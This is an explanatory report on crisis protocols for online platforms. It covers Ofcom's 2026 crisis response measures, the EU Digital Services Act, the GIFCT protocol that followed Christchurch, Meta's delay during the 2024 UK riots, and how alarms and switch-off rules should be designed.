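### Which tools are left?

Meta has since moved away from several of these tools. Samidh Chakrabarti, who led the team behind the break-glass measures, noted in August 2022 that Meta had not mentioned any temporary ranking changes in its plans for that year's elections. In January 2025 Meta ended its US fact-checking programme, which had supplied the verdicts it needed to demote people who repeatedly shared false posts. It also said it would stop demoting most posts that its software only predicted might break the rules, and would recommend more political content.

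Meta justified the change by citing its systems' mistakes, estimating that one or two of every ten removals in December 2024 may have been wrong. That estimate supports a higher standard for removing posts, but is less relevant to temporary demotion, where each mistake does less harm.

X's "negativity" rule could slow a rumour without anyone having to judge whether it was true, but it was switched off in the code X published. X users can still choose the chronological feed. Gauthier and colleagues found that X's ranked feed demotes traditional news outlets, which Facebook's emergency ranking promoted in 2020.

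## Who decides that a crisis has begun, and what must happen then?

Attacks and riots, unlike elections, come without notice, so someone has to recognise that one has begun. A crisis protocol is a company's written plan for recognising a crisis and responding to it. It sets out who decides that a crisis has begun and which measures staff then switch on. In June 2026, after pressure following the Southport riots, the British communications regulator Ofcom decided to recommend such plans to many social media companies.

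### Ofcom's definition

Ofcom's *Crisis response protocol* (2026) defines a crisis as an "extraordinary situation" that poses a "serious threat" to public safety in the United Kingdom. The threat must also be highly likely to have resulted from, or to cause, a significant increase in certain illegal content or content harmful to children on the platform.

Online content can help cause a crisis, or a crisis can lead to a surge of harmful content. For example, posts calling for attacks on mosques may help to start a riot, or a terrorist may livestream a shooting that many people then copy and share. A gas explosion that kills 20 people would not count as a crisis unless it was also likely to bring a surge of such content, such as racial hatred. A crisis can be local, and an event abroad can count if it seriously threatens public safety in Britain.

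### From the first signs to the review

The measures ask a company to do the following:

1. **Prepare.** The company writes its protocol, chooses the indicators it will watch, and names a crisis team that includes people senior enough to take decisions.
2. **Watch.** Ofcom's examples of external indicators include news reports and information from the police, emergency planners, specialist charities and other platforms. Internal ones include a jump in complaints or in posts that break the rules.
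3. **Decide.** The company itself determines whether a crisis is happening or likely on its service.
4. **Respond.** It deploys the team and its chosen measures "as soon as reasonably practicable". A large service also opens a dedicated channel through which the police can contact it.
5. **Review.** When the crisis ends, or after 90 days if that is sooner, the company records its key decisions, assesses whether the protocol worked and corrects any faults.

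Because step 4 follows step 3, the dedicated police channel may not exist when a warning would save the most time, though the police can still warn the company by other routes. Ofcom's *Draft amendments to the Protection of Children Code of Practice* (2026) would require the channel only once the company has determined that a crisis is occurring or likely. Uber's contact in the New South Wales transport centre, by contrast, is there to tell the company that something has gone wrong.

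Ofcom expects the cost to be small. Based on its estimates, a large service would spend roughly £7,000 to £22,000 on writing the protocol, training the team and opening the police channel, and another £7,000 to £25,000 on the review after a crisis. A small service would spend about £1,200 to £5,800 on the protocol and training. These figures exclude the time of moderators moved from other work.

### Which services the measures cover

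The measures apply to user-to-user services, where people can see what other users post. They cover large services with a medium or high risk of at least one of the relevant harms, and smaller services only if the risk is high. The illegal harms are terrorism, hate, foreign interference, and a single category for harassment, stalking, threats and abuse. Parallel measures cover abusive, hateful and violent content on services that children are likely to use.

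Several respondents to Ofcom's consultation wanted small community sites left out. Ofcom kept the high-risk ones in because harmful material often starts on small services and spreads to large ones. But it exempted them from the police channel, since the police might otherwise have to manage hundreds of lines.

Companies do not have to follow Ofcom's codes. According to the *Explanatory Memorandum to Draft Amendments (No. 2) to the Illegal Content Codes*, from Britain's science and technology department, a company that takes the recommended steps counts as complying with the related duties in the Online Safety Act 2023. A company that takes other steps is not automatically in breach, but it must show that they work just as well. Courts and Ofcom must take the codes into account where they are relevant.

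The government laid the crisis amendments before Parliament on 18 June 2026 for 40 days. If neither House objects, Ofcom can issue them, and they take effect 21 days later. Separate amendments on intimate images went before Parliament on 1 June and came into force on 30 September, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications published draft consolidated illegal content codes of practice*. At the same pace, the crisis amendments would have taken effect in mid-October, but this date is unconfirmed.

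### What Ofcom left out

Charities and companies asked Ofcom to include environmental disasters, pandemics and other health emergencies. Ofcom refused to include those with no direct link to illegal content or content harmful to children, because its codes exist to help companies meet their duties about such content. A false flood warning could therefore fall outside the measures even if it endangered thousands of people.

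Ofcom excluded false claims for the same reason, unless they amount to illegal content or content harmful to children. The measures clearly cover threats against asylum seekers like those made during the riots that prompted them. They may not cover many of the posts that repeated the false name of the Southport attacker, because Britain's offence of sending false communications requires the sender to know that the message is false, and many people who repeated the name may have believed it.

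The measures also exclude search services, because Ofcom found little evidence that they spread illegal content quickly in a crisis. Ofcom may be right about illegal content, but the measures would not apply if a data void again led Google's search results to show false claims that an innocent man had carried out a shooting.

Several groups also wanted a measure to promote reliable information. Ofcom agreed that people need such information but pointed to its separate media literacy work, which encourages companies to label content and direct users to trustworthy sources. Ofcom's crisis measures therefore do not include a ranking change like the one Facebook made in 2020 to favour reliable news.

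### Moderation and recommenders

All of Ofcom's example responses concern moderation. A company might assign more moderators, update their guidance, have staff look through trending posts, or search for keywords. The list is not exhaustive, so a company could also slow reshares or stop recommending new groups. But it could follow the measures without changing what its recommender system optimizes for.

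Ofcom's next package, in autumn 2026, deals with recommenders only narrowly. *Updates to Ofcom's Online Safety Codes of Practice* (Murray, 2026), a statement by the minister responsible for online safety, describes a measure to keep suspected illegal content out of children's recommended feeds while the company assesses it. This could help in an emergency, because software could hold back a suspect post before a moderator reaches it. But the measure protects only children, and a false rumour that breaks no law would still reach them. The government laid the package before Parliament on 16 November, so its 40-day scrutiny period had not ended by early December.

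### The European Union's two routes

The European Union's Digital Services Act defines a crisis more broadly than Ofcom does. Under Article 36, a crisis exists when extraordinary circumstances seriously threaten "public security or public health" in the EU or a significant part of it. A pandemic can qualify even if it leads to no illegal posts.

Article 36 also gives the decision to a public authority. A board of national regulators recommends action, and the European Commission can then order very large platforms and search engines to assess whether they are contributing to the threat, take proportionate measures and report back. The platforms choose the measures. An order can last up to three months, and the Commission can extend it by up to three more.

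Under Article 48, the Commission draws up voluntary protocols with the companies in advance. A protocol must set out what counts as the emergency, who activates it, how long it lasts and how participants will protect basic rights. It must also provide for a public report afterwards, whereas Ofcom lets companies keep their reviews private. Unlike Ofcom's measures, those in a protocol can include displaying official information prominently.

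The Commission had not used Article 36 by the end of 2025. When Hamas attacked Israel in October 2023, the board did not yet exist, and the Commission used its ordinary powers to demand information from X, Meta and TikTok. In November 2025 it announced plans for a protocol on incidents and crises under the Act, as part of its European Democracy Shield programme. The EU therefore has a strong legal power but little experience of how quickly the Commission and 27 countries' regulators could use it.

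### The protocol that followed Christchurch

On 15 March 2019 a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and streamed part of the attack live on Facebook for 17 minutes. Facebook's software did not flag the video. A user first reported it 29 minutes after the stream began, and by Facebook's count the original had about 4,000 views before the company removed it. In the next 24 hours, people tried to upload about 1.5 million copies. Facebook blocked 1.2 million of them during the upload and had to find and remove the other 300,000 or so afterwards.

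The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, an industry body, then set up its Content Incident Protocol. When the Forum activates the protocol, member companies alert one another and share hashes, which are digital fingerprints that let software recognise copies of a file. The Forum first used the protocol in October 2019, after an attack on a synagogue in Halle, Germany.

The trigger is deliberately narrow. An attacker's or accomplice's footage of a murder or attempted murder must be spreading online. Staff can check that in minutes, without judging whether a situation is "extraordinary", but the protocol does not apply to most emergencies. After the Southport attack, for example, the problem was a rumour that people could put in their own words, and no fingerprint could match every version.

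Copies of a video can spread on other sites even when the original broadcast is stopped quickly. In May 2022 a gunman killed ten people at a supermarket in Buffalo, New York, and the streaming site Twitch cut off his broadcast within two minutes of the first shots. A copy on another site, Streamable, still drew more than three million views. Ofcom acknowledges that co-operation between platforms can help but leaves it voluntary.

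### Meta's protocol and the UK riots

Meta launched its own Crisis Policy Protocol in 2022. The Oversight Board, which Meta set up and funds to review its moderation decisions, had asked for such a policy in 2021, when it ruled on the suspension of Donald Trump's accounts. The protocol lists conditions that may indicate a crisis, along with temporary measures Meta can choose from.

In April 2025 the Board ruled on three Facebook posts from the riots of 2024. One called for people to smash mosques and set fire to buildings where migrants lived. The other two used what appeared to be AI-generated pictures to stir up hostility towards Muslims, and one of them gave a time and place to gather. Meta had left all three up, and the Board decided it should have removed them.

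Meta did not designate the UK a high-risk location until 6 August, eight days after the attack and a week after the first riot. All three posts had already appeared by then. The Board criticised Meta for being too slow and recommended that it choose core criteria that, when met, would be enough to activate the protocol immediately. Under Meta's existing approach, every condition on its list could be met without anyone having to act.

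Ofcom's measures would not necessarily have prevented that delay. Under them, a company should act promptly once it has determined that there is a crisis, but Meta was slow to make that determination.

### Why good alarms are mostly false

Real crises are so rare that even accurate software would raise mostly false alarms, which is why companies don't let it trigger the protocol.

Suppose software watches 500 cities every day, and 20 real crises happen in a year. That gives 500 × 365 = 182,500 city-days, of which 182,480 are quiet. If the software raises a false alarm on 0.5% of quiet days, the yearly total is

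182,480 × 0.005 = 912

The software raises no alarm on 99.5% of quiet days. Even if it also detects all 20 crises, 912 of its 932 alarms, or about 98%, are false.

| False-alarm rate per city per day | False alarms a year | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 912 | 2% |
| 0.1% | 182 | 10% |
| 0.01% | 18 | 52% |

Requiring two signals greatly reduces false alarms if the signals' errors are unrelated. If each signal gives a false alarm on 0.5% of quiet days, both do so on only 0.0025%, or about five times a year. But requiring both also misses more real crises. If each signal detects 90% of them, the pair detects only 81%, or about 16 of the 20. The errors may well be related, too, since a football final can bring both a rush for cars and a burst of angry posts.

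### Automatic, human and government triggers

A person can check each alarm before anything changes. The 932 alarms come to fewer than three a day, which is not much work for a staffed security centre. But someone who has just dismissed 46 false alarms may dismiss the 47th too, even if it is real. Human judgement also adds delay, even when the facts are plain. In Sydney, Uber's staff defended the surge before ending it.

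Software can act faster, and false alarms matter less if it makes only a mild, brief change. If each alarm imposed a moderate fare cap for 15 minutes while somebody checked the news, the 912 false alarms would cause 228 hours of unnecessary caps, out of nearly 4.4 million hours across the 500 cities. The share of affected rides would be higher, because false alarms would tend to come on the busiest nights. The harm still seems modest, but it would be much harder to justify removing posts automatically 912 times a year.

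A government has information that companies lack, and its decision can apply to all of them at once. But official declarations are often slow, and politicians may have their own reasons for calling something a crisis. Ofcom also argues that no public body has round-the-clock access to platforms' internal data, and that harmful content may surge on one service and barely appear on another. This is a good reason not to use a single trigger for crisis measures on every feed, but it is less persuasive for ride-hailing, where the threat is on the streets rather than in online content.

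Companies can use official information and still make the decision themselves. On the night of the London Bridge attack, the police posted a warning 22 minutes before Uber switched off surge pricing near the scene. If that warning had automatically triggered a provisional cap on fares, riders would have faced high fares for about half as long, and Uber's staff could still have lifted the cap if the warning proved mistaken.

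It is probably best for software or an official warning to trigger a mild measure at once, and for a person to decide within minutes whether to strengthen or cancel it. Ofcom rejected a tiered system because several levels could make protocols complex and delay the response, especially at small companies. That is a fair objection to the five-stage framework that Full Fact, a fact-checking charity, designed for misinformation. Two levels would be less of a burden, and they would let a company respond mildly before it is sure there is a crisis. If its only choice were a full response or none, it would have a strong reason to wait.

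### When to switch off

Ofcom wants a crisis protocol to end when the conditions for a crisis no longer hold, and after 90 days at the latest. A company that still has a problem by then should change its everyday procedures. In Ofcom's explanatory statement, the 90 days run from the company's decision that there is a crisis, but in the draft children's code they run from the start of the crisis. A company that took eight days to decide, as Meta did, would have 82 days left under the code. The deadline in the code also applies only to the review, and the limit on the measures themselves appears only in the statement.

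A time limit keeps emergency powers from becoming permanent by neglect, but it does not prevent a company from ending them too early. On 26 October 2020, Facebook began demoting posts likely to incite violence. A 90-day limit would have let it continue until 24 January 2021, after the Capitol riot on 6 January. But Facebook stopped on 3 December because its warning signs had faded, and Ofcom's rule would have allowed that.

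One way to reduce that risk is to make a measure harder to switch off than on. A company might start it when reports of incitement reach three times their usual level, but stop it only after reports have stayed below one and a half times the usual level for two weeks. It could also keep the measure on longer if a known date, such as an inauguration, is close. With a single threshold, the measure can switch on and off every time reports cross it.

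### Objections to Ofcom's measures

About 50 organisations and individuals commented on the proposals, which had broad support. Some critics feared that the measures would give the state emergency powers over speech. *Ofcom introduces crisis response measures under the Online Safety Act codes* (Antoniou, 2026), a summary for a European legal journal, confirms that Ofcom cannot declare a crisis under the measures. A minister can direct Ofcom to make companies say publicly what they are doing about a threat to public safety, public health or national security. Companies should consider such a notice, but they still decide for themselves whether a crisis has begun.

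This addresses the fear of formal powers better than the fear of informal pressure. A company that hears from the police during a riot may remove whatever they mention, whether or not it is illegal. Ofcom says that the police should use the channel to share information, and that the channel does not replace the legal process for obtaining users' data. It also admits that companies may put speed before accuracy and wrongly remove lawful posts, including political and religious ones. It considers this risk proportionate because crises are rare. The public will find it hard to check whether such removals happen, because companies do not have to publish their reviews, though Ofcom can ask to see them.

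Respondents also called the definition's terms "extraordinary situation" and "serious threat" vague, and asked how large an increase in harmful content has to be before it is "significant". Ofcom replied that the ordinary meaning of the words is clear enough, and that no single threshold would suit every service. Its second point is sound, since a rise from 10 to 100 threatening posts would be alarming on a small forum but unnoticeable on Facebook. But companies could set their own thresholds and report them to Ofcom in advance, and they could be required to explain any failure to act on them. This would keep the flexibility and make it harder for a company to argue after a riot that its threshold had never been met.

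Others worried that companies would act too late. The think tank Demos proposed a limit of eight hours, citing research that harmful content peaks in the first hours of a crisis. Ofcom accepted that research but said there was too little evidence to support one deadline for all services, and settled for "as soon as reasonably practicable". Eight hours would be far too long for a livestreamed attack. A deadline that ran from the company's own decision would not have shortened Meta's eight-day delay. To cover such delays, the deadline would have to run from an outside event, such as the first police warning.

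### Prices and adverts

Ofcom's crisis measures cover content that users encounter on online services, not fares or shop prices, so Uber could leave surge pricing on after an attack without departing from any of them. The industry protocol that followed the Christchurch attacks does not cover prices either. Price-gouging laws, caps that particular governments have negotiated, and companies' own policies limit those prices instead.

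Adverts are not covered much better. None of Ofcom's example responses deals with how an auction chooses adverts, and an advert for a holster is not illegal content just because it appears beside a call to riot. The EU's rules go further, because the measures the Commission can draw on under Article 36 include changes to recommender and advertising systems. It could therefore require a very large platform to deal with adverts that contributed significantly to a serious threat. It could not use that power to stop pushchair adverts after a stillbirth, because one family's loss does not threaten public security or public health.

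The EU's list does not mention prices. The Digital Services Act probably does not cover Uber's fares, because the EU's highest court ruled in 2017 that the company's service connecting passengers with non-professional drivers was a transport service and not merely an online one.
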